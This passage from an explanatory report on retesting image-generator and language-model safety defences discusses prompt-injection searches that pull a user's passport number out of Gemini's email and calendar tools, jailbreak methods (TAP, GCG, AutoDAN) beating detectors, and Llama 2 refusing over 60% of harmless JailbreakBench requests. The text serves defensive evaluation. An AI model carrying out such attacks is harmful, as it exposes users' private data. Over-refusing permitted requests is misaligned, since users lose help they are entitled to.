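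The team began by attacking Gemini 2.0. It used a language model to turn the successful attacks into thousands more, paired them with safe responses and trained Gemini 2.5 on the results. Adversarial training of concept-erased models works in a similar way. The team then replayed 1,799 prompts containing attacks it had developed against Gemini 2.0. These prompts involved five tools that the training hadn't covered. The attacks succeeded 92% of the time on Gemini 2.0 and 18% on Gemini 2.5.

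The team then ran new searches against Gemini 2.5 itself. The table gives the success rate of the best hidden instruction that each search found, when the attacker wanted the user's passport number:

| Search method | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
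| Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

TAP and Actor-Critic repeatedly rewrite the hidden instruction in ordinary language, while Beam Search adds random tokens to it. The training had covered the email tool but not the calendar tool.

The average success rate across the six comparisons fell from 89% to 42%. But an attacker would choose the best method, and for the calendar that was TAP, which became only slightly less effective. If the team had run only Beam Search, it would have seen the calendar attack's success rate fall from 98.6% to zero. Shi and colleagues say that without the new attacks they would have wrongly concluded that Gemini 2.5 was more robust than it is.

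The 18% and 94.6% rates aren't directly comparable, because the first covers many instructions and several tools, while the second is for the best instruction in one situation. On Gemini 2.0, the same two kinds of test gave 92% and 100%, a gap of 8 points, compared with 77 on Gemini 2.5. This suggests the new searches explain much of the difference, although rates so close to 100% leave little room for a gap.

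Old attacks are still worth replaying. In an earlier experiment, the team gave Gemini 2.0 eight additional defences and attacked each one with the three methods. The old attacks did better than attacks developed against the defended model in eight of the 24 cases, and the new attacks did at least as well in the other 16. The team suspects an effect like gradient masking, so testers should run both kinds of attack and judge the defence by the worse result.

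Improvements in the model may also have made the patch less effective. Shi and colleagues found that models better at following instructions are sometimes easier to attack, and they think Gemini 2.5's greater ability partly explains why it resisted TAP and Actor-Critic less well than it resisted Beam Search. Similarly, an image generator that understands vague requests better might also understand disguised ones better.

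Combining defences helped considerably. When the team added a warning to the prompt telling Gemini not to reveal private information, TAP's success rate in the calendar test fell from 94.6% to 6.2%. With Gemini 2.0, the warning alone gave a rate of 10.8%. But the warning has a drawback that attack tests alone would not reveal. The team says it may be difficult to use in a real product, because users sometimes want Gemini to share their information with people they trust.

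The routine doesn't need a large budget. TAP found its best calendar instruction for Gemini 2.5 after 2,160 queries, and the team estimates that creating a highly successful attack on Gemini 2.0 Flash cost less than $10. At two seconds per picture, an image developer could generate 2,160 test pictures on one processor in 72 minutes after every patch.

### New versions need new tests

A new version of a generator may differ in its training data, text encoder and filters, so earlier results may not apply to it. *Image-Perfect Imperfections* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) compared three versions of Stable Diffusion released between October 2022 and July 2023, using the same 1,334 prompts and making ten pictures per prompt with each version. A safety checker flagged an average of 20.9% of the pictures from version 1.5, 14.4% from version 2.1 and 11.3% from Stable Diffusion XL.

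The improvement is probably real, at least for sexual content, because the developers had removed some adult pictures from version 2.1's training data. But the choice of prompts may exaggerate it. Wu and colleagues took 400 of the prompts from collections of early Stable Diffusion pictures, choosing only those whose pictures were already labelled unsafe. Prompts selected because an old version produced unsafe pictures from them will tend to make later versions look better.

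Other results got worse. When the team asked for pictures of people in ten occupations without specifying gender, version 1.5 showed only one gender for two occupations, and Stable Diffusion XL did so for eight. A developer who retested only for unsafe content would have missed this.

The updates also made fake-image detectors less accurate. One detector, trained to recognise fake images from version 1.5, identified 98.4% of them but only 36.7% of those from Stable Diffusion XL, even though the prompts were the same. Another detector, which also used text, fell from 96.0% to 81.7%. After the team retrained it on pictures from the newer versions, it reached at least 96.6% on all three versions. A safety judge trained on an old generator's pictures could lose accuracy in the same way, although detecting violations is a different task from detecting fakes.

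In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) found the opposite safety trend over a longer period. They tested 17 open models released from October 2022 to early 2026 on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts. The share of pictures that their main judge, LlavaGuard, rated unsafe rose by about 6 percentage points a year. The rise wasn't smooth, and the correlation between release date and unsafe share was moderate (0.58).

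The two studies don't necessarily conflict. Wu and colleagues used Stable Diffusion's own safety checker, which mainly targets sexual content, while LlavaGuard covers nine categories. In the newer study, nudity stayed about the same while hate and self-harm rose most. Friedrich and colleagues suggest that developers filtered out sexual pictures and paid less attention to other categories.

They also point out that newer models may score worse simply because they more accurately draw what people ask for. This explanation suits Friedrich's employer, Black Forest Labs, which makes the FLUX generators, but it is reasonable. An old model that can't draw a convincing wound will pass a gore test without any safety measures.

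Neither study designed new attacks for each model. Wu and colleagues mostly used prompts collected from users. Friedrich and colleagues call 9,000 of their prompts adversarial, but they gave every model the same list. The results are useful for comparing versions, but the versions might rank differently under attacks adapted to each one.

### How training changes alter safety

To find out how much training data matters, Friedrich and colleagues trained the same generator several times and changed only the data. LlavaGuard labelled the training pictures, and the team varied the share of unsafe ones:

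| Unsafe share of training pictures | Unsafe share of generated pictures |
|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% |
| 1.2% | 20.6% |
| 5% | 25.5% |
| 9.6% | 26.4% |

The model trained without unsafe pictures also did best under three other judges, though the absolute rates differed. The team repeated training for three of the shares and got rates within 0.4 points of the first run, so luck in training doesn't explain the pattern.

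The models differed only on the 9,000 prompts meant to elicit unsafe pictures. On the other 1,000 prompts, about 1% of each model's pictures were unsafe. A developer who checked a new version only with harmless requests wouldn't notice that its training data had made it easier to misuse.

The proportion of unsafe pictures mattered more than their number. The team put the same 96,000 unsafe pictures into a dataset of about 8 million and into one of 1 million. The model trained on the larger dataset produced unsafe pictures 20.6% of the time, and the one trained on the smaller dataset did so 26.2% of the time. A developer who trains the next version on less data can therefore make it less safe, even if the number of unsafe pictures stays the same.

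Even after the team filtered the data more strictly, keeping only pictures that all four judges considered safe, 13.6% of the generated pictures were unsafe. The team thinks the model can combine harmless things it has learned into a harmful scene. Replacing the usual text encoder with one trained for safety lowered the rate from 16.6% to 9.6%, so the effects of changing different parts of the system can add up.

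The team then fine-tuned the models on a small set of attractive pictures that all four judges had rated safe. This made every model less safe, in line with the findings of *SPQR*. The model trained without unsafe pictures got worse by 8.7 points, from 16.6% to 25.3%, nearly the rate that the model trained on 5% unsafe pictures had before fine-tuning. Models originally trained on some unsafe pictures got worse by 4.4 to 6.0 points. Filtering still helped, but the gap between the cleanest model and the one trained on 9.6% unsafe pictures shrank from 9.8 points to 6.9.

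Friedrich and colleagues think fine-tuning may have made the models more capable and realistic, and so better at drawing unsafe scenes. Developers often fine-tune a model shortly before release to make its pictures more attractive, so they need to repeat the safety tests on the finished version.

### Hosted services and released weights

The operator of a hosted service can patch it for everyone at once, and users can't keep the old version. The operator can also check its logs for people trying variants of the blocked prompt. If the patch blocks too many harmless requests, the operator can withdraw it just as quickly. But a company that offers the same generator through several products has to check each of them, because their filters may differ.

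A patch to a hosted service may stop working when the operator changes the model. OpenAI has released Images 2.5 and Images 2.6 since Mindgard's report in June, and either could respond differently to prompts that the June safeguards didn't cover. OpenAI can rerun the reported prompts and their variants before each release, but outside testers have to wait until the new model is public.

A developer that releases a model's weights can patch only future copies. It can publish a safer version and ask people to switch, but anyone who wants to make forbidden pictures has a good reason to keep the old one. An attack that works on the released model will keep working on every unchanged copy, so publishing the attack creates a risk that a later patch can't remove.

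Friedrich and colleagues consider changes to the training data more durable than defences that act during generation, because users can strip those defences out. But their own fine-tuning results show that this durability is limited. Before releasing weights, a developer should test the model without its filters and after the kinds of fine-tuning that users commonly do. It should also keep testing old releases for as long as people use them.

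## Stating a safety claim with a scope, a date and conditions for retesting

A retest gives an attack success rate for one version of a system on one date. The developer then has to report that rate in words that will still be true after the next release. "Our generator blocks 99% of harmful requests" fails this test, because nobody can tell later which generator, requests or attacks it refers to. Fang and colleagues make a similar point about language models by writing the rate as

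ASR = f(dataset, model, judge, protocol).

The choice of attack matters just as much. In their tests, attacks on the chat model GPT-5.1 succeeded 29.5% of the time on average, but the rates for individual attacks ranged from 0% to 94%. A claim about a defended image generator must also include the version of each filter, because an operator can change a filter without changing the model.

### A complete example

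This is an invented claim about an invented service, and all its numbers are invented too.

| Part of the claim | Invented example |
|---|---|
| System | Generator 4.2 with prompt filter 11 and image filter 7, from 2 to 13 November 2026 |
| Forbidden content | Graphic gore, as defined in the policy of 1 September 2026 |
| Threat model | The attacker sends only text, sees a picture or a refusal, and has read the public description of the filters |
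| Attack library | 11 attacks dated 30 September 2026 or earlier, plus one that two testers designed for these filters in ten days |
| Attempts allowed | Five pictures per request with each attack, 60 in all |
| Result | At least one forbidden picture for 4 of 500 requests (0.8%); with the filters off, 355 of 500 (71%) |
| Judge | An automatic judge that caught 92% of 400 known violations from this generator; people confirmed every picture counted as a success |
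| Uncertainty | 95% upper limit of 1.8%, or about 2.0% after allowing for violations the judge missed |
| Cost to harmless requests | The filters refused 31 of 2,000 (1.6%) |
| Testers | The developer's staff; an outside team repeated a fifth of the test and could publish without approval |
| Retest | By 13 May 2027, or sooner after a change to the generator, filters or policy, a new kind of input, a new attack within the threat model, or a confirmed forbidden picture |

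The result describes what happened in November, so later events can make it out of date but not false. If someone repeats the 12 attacks on the unchanged system and succeeds on 5% of requests, one of the two tests probably contains a mistake, because 5% is well above the upper limit. If someone publishes a new text attack that succeeds 40% of the time, the November result is still accurate, but the developer has to retest and can't keep citing it as evidence of current safety. An attack that starts from an uploaded picture is outside the threat model. It would become relevant if the service began to accept uploads, which would also trigger a retest.

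The six-month deadline is a judgement call. It is there to catch changes that nobody reported and attack papers that nobody noticed.

The refusal rate on harmless requests depends on which requests the testers choose. *JailbreakBench* pairs each of its 100 harmful requests with a harmless one on the same topic. The chat model Vicuna refused 9% of the harmless requests, while Llama 2 refused more than 60%, so some of Llama 2's resistance to attacks may come from refusing too much. Some of the harmless requests are borderline, and *JailbreakBench* describes the check as a quick way to spot overcautious models, not a full test of usefulness.

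A safety claim can also define its scope by how much an attacker spends instead of how many attempts they make. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (29 July 2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates what an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak four language models reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak (one that works across many requests) below an estimated $14,000. A cost is easier to relate to real attackers than a number of attempts, but it can fall quickly when someone publishes a better method, so it needs a date even more than a success rate does.

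### What zero successes can prove

Suppose a tester makes n independent attempts and none succeeds. If the true success rate is p, the probability of that result is (1−p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With no successes in 300 attempts, the true rate could therefore still be as high as 1%. A limit of 0.1% takes about 3,000 attempts, and every success raises the limit:

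| Successes | Approximate upper limit | With 300 attempts | With 3,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 1.0% | 0.10% |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 1.6% | 0.16% |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 2.1% | 0.21% |
| 4 | 9.2/n | 3.1% | 0.31% |

The formula only works for independent attempts, and 300 pictures aren't necessarily 300 independent attempts. If they come from ten prompts, and each prompt either always works or never does, the tester has made only ten independent attempts, and the upper limit rises from 1% to 26%.

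Violations that the judge misses also raise the limit. If the judge catches 70% of violations and flags none in 300 attempts, the limit is about 3/(0.7 × 300), or 1.4%. This correction assumes that the judge catches the same share of violations in the new test as it did in the images used to measure its recall.

Checking a sample of the unflagged pictures is a useful safeguard, but it is weaker than it looks when the safety claim is about the number of requests on which attacks succeeded. The invented test produced 30,000 pictures. If people check 300 unflagged ones and find no violations, up to 1% of the rest, or about 300 pictures, could still be violations. If each came from a different request, the attacks would have succeeded on at least 300 of the 500 requests. Reviewing every picture from a random selection of requests avoids this problem, though it takes more work.

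The formula also doesn't apply if a developer patches each failure and reruns the same 300 requests until none succeeds. The developer has then fitted the defence to those requests, so the final test needs new ones.

Even a perfect test of this kind covers only attacks like those in the sample. Suppose known attacks succeed 1% of the time, and a new attack that succeeds 90% of the time later accounts for a tenth of all attempts. The overall rate becomes

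0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 90% = 9.9%.

If every attacker switches to the new method, the attack success rate is 90%. Repeating the old attacks a million times would give a very precise estimate of their 1% success rate but no information about how often the new method succeeds.

### Testing on attacks that appeared later

A time-split test gives some evidence of how a defence handles new attacks. The tester chooses a cut-off date, builds the defence using only attacks published before it, and scores the defence on attacks published afterwards. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) did this for programs that detect jailbreak prompts sent to language models.

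Their dataset contains 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests from February to December 2023. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks come from 76 reusable templates on JailbreakChat, a website where users voted on which ones worked. The team had no record of how often people used each template, so it simulated ten uses a day, with half weighted towards the templates with the most votes and half towards those gaining votes fastest. Another 900 came from online forums and communities, after the team sorted and relabelled the original data.

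A detector trained on the first month and then left alone got worse. Its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months. The team compared it with detectors retrained every week, setting each one to flag 0.1% of harmless requests by mistake:

| Detector | Jailbreaks caught |
|---|---|
| Trained on the first month only | 95.8% |
| Retrained weekly on labels from people | 99.7% |
| Retrained weekly on its own labels | 99.7% |

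Retraining the detector on its own labels worked because the jailbreaks changed slowly. Each week's detector could still recognise most of the new ones and label them correctly for training the next detector. The method was less reliable when the first detector had only a week of human-labelled data. In that case, at a looser false-alarm rate of 0.3%, weekly retraining caught 97.3% of jailbreaks, while the least frequent retraining schedule caught 95.5%, the same as never retraining.

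The detector did much worse on two kinds of automated attack absent from the dataset. It caught 14% of the GCG prompts that produced harmful answers and 10% of the AutoDAN prompts that did. JailbreakBench's ranking dates GCG to 27 July 2023, in the middle of the period the dataset covers. Piet and colleagues left it out because they limited the dataset to jailbreaks written by people. A time split can therefore give reassuring results because the testers left out some kinds of attack, even if they handled the dates correctly.

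They also built a monitor that checks a prompt's effect rather than its wording. When a prompt produces a harmful answer, the monitor separates the reusable part from the specific request and tries it on ten other harmful requests. If the answers cover at least five kinds of harm, it reports a jailbreak. The monitor caught 79% of the successful GCG prompts and 51% of the AutoDAN ones. It did worse than the retrained detector on ordinary jailbreaks, so the team suggests using it to alert human analysts to new threats.

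The study probably understates how fast a detector becomes outdated. It assumes that attackers don't know about the detector, so none of the later jailbreaks is an adaptive attack. In addition, the detector was a version of Llama 3.2, which Meta released in 2024, after all the jailbreaks in the dataset had appeared. Its original training text may therefore have included some of the attacks that the study treats as future ones.

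The same leak could affect image generators, whose filters often use recent language models. A strict time split would use only components that existed at the cut-off date. Testers would then run later attacks in order of publication, report a rate for each, move the cut-off forward and repeat. Lu and colleagues' tests of the concept-erasure method STEREO are an informal example. They designed the diffusion completion attack after STEREO existed, and the attack's ten-step version recovered erased subjects more often than learned embeddings did.

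Testers need many later attacks as well as many prompts. If a defence withstands all five attacks published after the cut-off, and those five are a random sample of new attacks, up to 45% of new attacks could still beat it.

### How two public rankings handle corrections

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) describes a public ranking of image classifiers by robust accuracy, the share of pictures that a classifier still labels correctly under attack. The maintainers test each entry with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks run in sequence. They run each attack only on the pictures that withstood the previous ones, and they count a picture as a failure if any attack succeeds.

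A new entry needs a public paper and a copy of the model. The maintainers exclude classifiers that generally have no usable gradient, involve randomness or run an optimisation each time they label an image. Standard attacks often fail on these classifiers, but that doesn't show that they are robust. The rule against randomness would exclude nearly every image generator, so a similar ranking for generators would need different rules.

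The ranking has separate columns for the AutoAttack result and the lowest accuracy that any attack has achieved. Anyone can submit a stronger attack, and the lower figure then determines the entry's position. This has changed the top of the ranking, as RobustBench listed it in April 2026:

| Defence added to an existing model | AutoAttack | Best known attack | Existing model without it |
|---|---|---|---|
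| MeanSparse, first version | 75.28% | 73.10% | 73.71% |
| MeanSparse, second version | 72.08% | 68.94% | 71.07% |
| Stable Neural ODE | 71.28% | 64.20% | 66.56% |

All three additions looked like improvements under AutoAttack, but the resulting models were less robust than the models they were built on when tested with the best known attacks. The first MeanSparse entry would rank first by its AutoAttack score but is now second, behind the model without MeanSparse. The attacks that lowered the two MeanSparse scores used a smoother approximation in place of a step that disrupts the gradient. For Stable Neural ODE, attacks prepared on the existing model were enough to lower the score.

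AutoAttack also automatically displays a warning of unreliable results when its black-box attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the white-box attacks have finished. Croce and colleagues added the warning after testing k-Winners-Take-All, the defence that masks gradients on purpose. The model they tested had a reported accuracy of 52.4%. AutoAttack reduced this to 18.5%, and restarting the black-box attack 30 times reduced it to 7.4%. The warning appears on that entry but on neither of the MeanSparse entries, so a reported accuracy without a warning can still be too high.

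Of the 98 defended models in the ranking, only four have lost more than one percentage point to attacks outside the standard set. This may mean that AutoAttack works well on the kinds of model the rules allow, or that nobody has attacked the other 94 as hard.

*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) finds that AutoAttack changes pictures so noticeably that a simple detector could stop most of its attacks, and that other existing attacks do better against a system with such a detector. This is a fair criticism of using the ranking to predict real attacks, and Croce and colleagues also warn that a good score doesn't guarantee safety in use. But an attacker who knows about the detector can try to avoid it, as with any other defence.

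JailbreakBench has another source of error, the judge that decides whether an answer is harmful. RobustBench doesn't need one because it has the correct label for every picture. JailbreakBench's first version used Llama Guard, which missed 47% of the jailbreaks in a sample of 100 responses. The developers later switched to Llama 3 70B. On a new set of 300 responses, Llama Guard missed 60.9% of the jailbreaks, while Llama 3 70B missed 5.5% and wrongly flagged 11.6% of harmless cases. A rise in the attack success rate between the two versions could therefore come entirely from the new judge. The archive stores the models' answers as well as the prompts, so anyone can rescore old entries.

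*JailbreakBench* requires each submitted attack to include one prompt for each of 100 harmful requests on two models, Vicuna 13B and Llama 2 7B. Both date from 2023, and the optional GPT models aren't much newer. The ranking is still useful for comparing attacks under fixed conditions, but is a poor guide to how well they work on current models.

### Cost, overfitting and publication

The most demanding part of repeated testing is usually the skilled work of designing and checking adaptive attacks. RobustBench calls these evaluations very time-consuming and says they can't be standardised. Running known attacks can take far less effort. Croce and colleagues timed AutoAttack on four models and needed between 1.6 and 15.1 hours on one processor, and storing the ranking's models cost $2 a month. Image generators need more computing time because each attempt produces a new picture.

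Rerunning the attack library is cheaper than commissioning new adaptive attacks, so developers can do it whenever a filter changes and leave the new attacks until a major release or a claim's deadline. A small patch can still create a large weakness, so the rerun must be able to trigger new adaptive attacks sooner.

Another objection is that developers will fit their defences to any public test. The MeanSparse corrections show how a standard test can overstate progress, whether or not anyone tuned the defence to it. Attack researchers can overfit too. Croce and colleagues note that many new attacks were tested on the same two defended models, and that on one of them the best two attacks differed by only 0.03 percentage points. Such a small difference is little evidence of which attack would work better on other models.

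Keeping some tests secret makes overfitting harder, but it also prevents outsiders from checking those tests. As a compromise, testers can publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the secret test set before testing begins. When they later release the set or show it to an auditor, others can use the fingerprint to check whether it was changed. The operator of a hosted service still receives the secret prompts during testing, so it has to agree not to train on them.

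Publishing attacks is harder to justify for image generators than for language models. JailbreakBench gives three reasons for releasing its prompts: most attack code is already public, people can find most of the requested information with a search engine, and developers can train defences on the prompts. Its team also shared the prompts with leading AI companies before publication.

The second reason doesn't apply as well to image generators. A search engine may already provide the text that a jailbroken chatbot would write, but it can't provide a new fake intimate picture of a particular person, and the picture itself does the harm. The other two reasons are stronger, although public code is often much harder to use than a working prompt. It would be reasonable to publish the method in general terms, the success rate and the access it needs, and to give working prompts only to the developer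 and approved testers. For models with public weights, the prompts may need to stay private for much longer, because old copies never receive a patch.

Restricting access to the test prompts makes a result harder to reproduce. An outside team that has the prompts can repeat part of the test, as in the invented claim, so readers don't have to rely entirely on the developer's word.

### What outside testers depend on

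Outside testers can send prompts to a public service, but they often need the company's help to test the generator with its filters off. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) presents outside assessments as a way to check safety claims and find blind spots, but the company making the claims also decides what the assessors can see.

To evaluate GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, was given access by OpenAI to the final model, to a version without its usual safeguards, and to the model's unedited reasoning. For an image generator, access to a version without filters would let testers measure how much protection each filter adds. But METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post. METR disclosed this at the top of the post, which helps readers judge the result, but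 they can't tell what METR would have written without the approval requirement.

METR's evaluation covered a single model. Ongoing access would be more useful for repeated tests of an image generator, because testers could learn about a filter change when it happened instead of having to discover it from the outside.

### What EU law requires

The EU's ban on "nudification" tools gives developers of image generators a new reason to test. The ban covers AI systems that produce sexual or intimate images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Union*, the new provisions of the AI Act have applied since 2 December 2026.

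The Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026) reports that the provisional agreement of May bans apps made to create such images, and also bans placing a system on the EU market without reasonable safety measures to prevent them. A general-purpose image generator could therefore break the law if its safeguards are too weak. "Reasonable safety measures" doesn't specify a test, a maximum success rate for attacks or an interval between retests, so regulators and courts will probably have to settle what developers must do.

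The AI Act's explicit testing duty is narrower. Under the text adopted in 2024, developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" must evaluate them, including through adversarial testing, and document the results. The Act presumes systemic risk when training used more than 10^25 calculations, a threshold that many image generators probably don't reach. Under the safety chapter of the voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, developers of systemic-risk models should also run lighter evaluations at chosen trigger points, such as after a set time or when more users gain access, and keep monitoring models after release. The chapter concentrates on dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, so a company could follow it without regularly retesting a nudity filter.

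The AI Office and national authorities began enforcing the EU AI Act on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Transparency rules that took effect that day require labels on deepfakes and machine-readable marks on AI-generated content. These help people recognise fake pictures but don't stop a generator from making them.

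EU law sets no fixed timetable for retesting an ordinary image generator, but a developer accused of having inadequate safeguards will need evidence that they were reasonable. Dated tests of the version on sale, with records of the failures found and the patches made, would be much stronger evidence than a low attack success rate measured on an earlier release.
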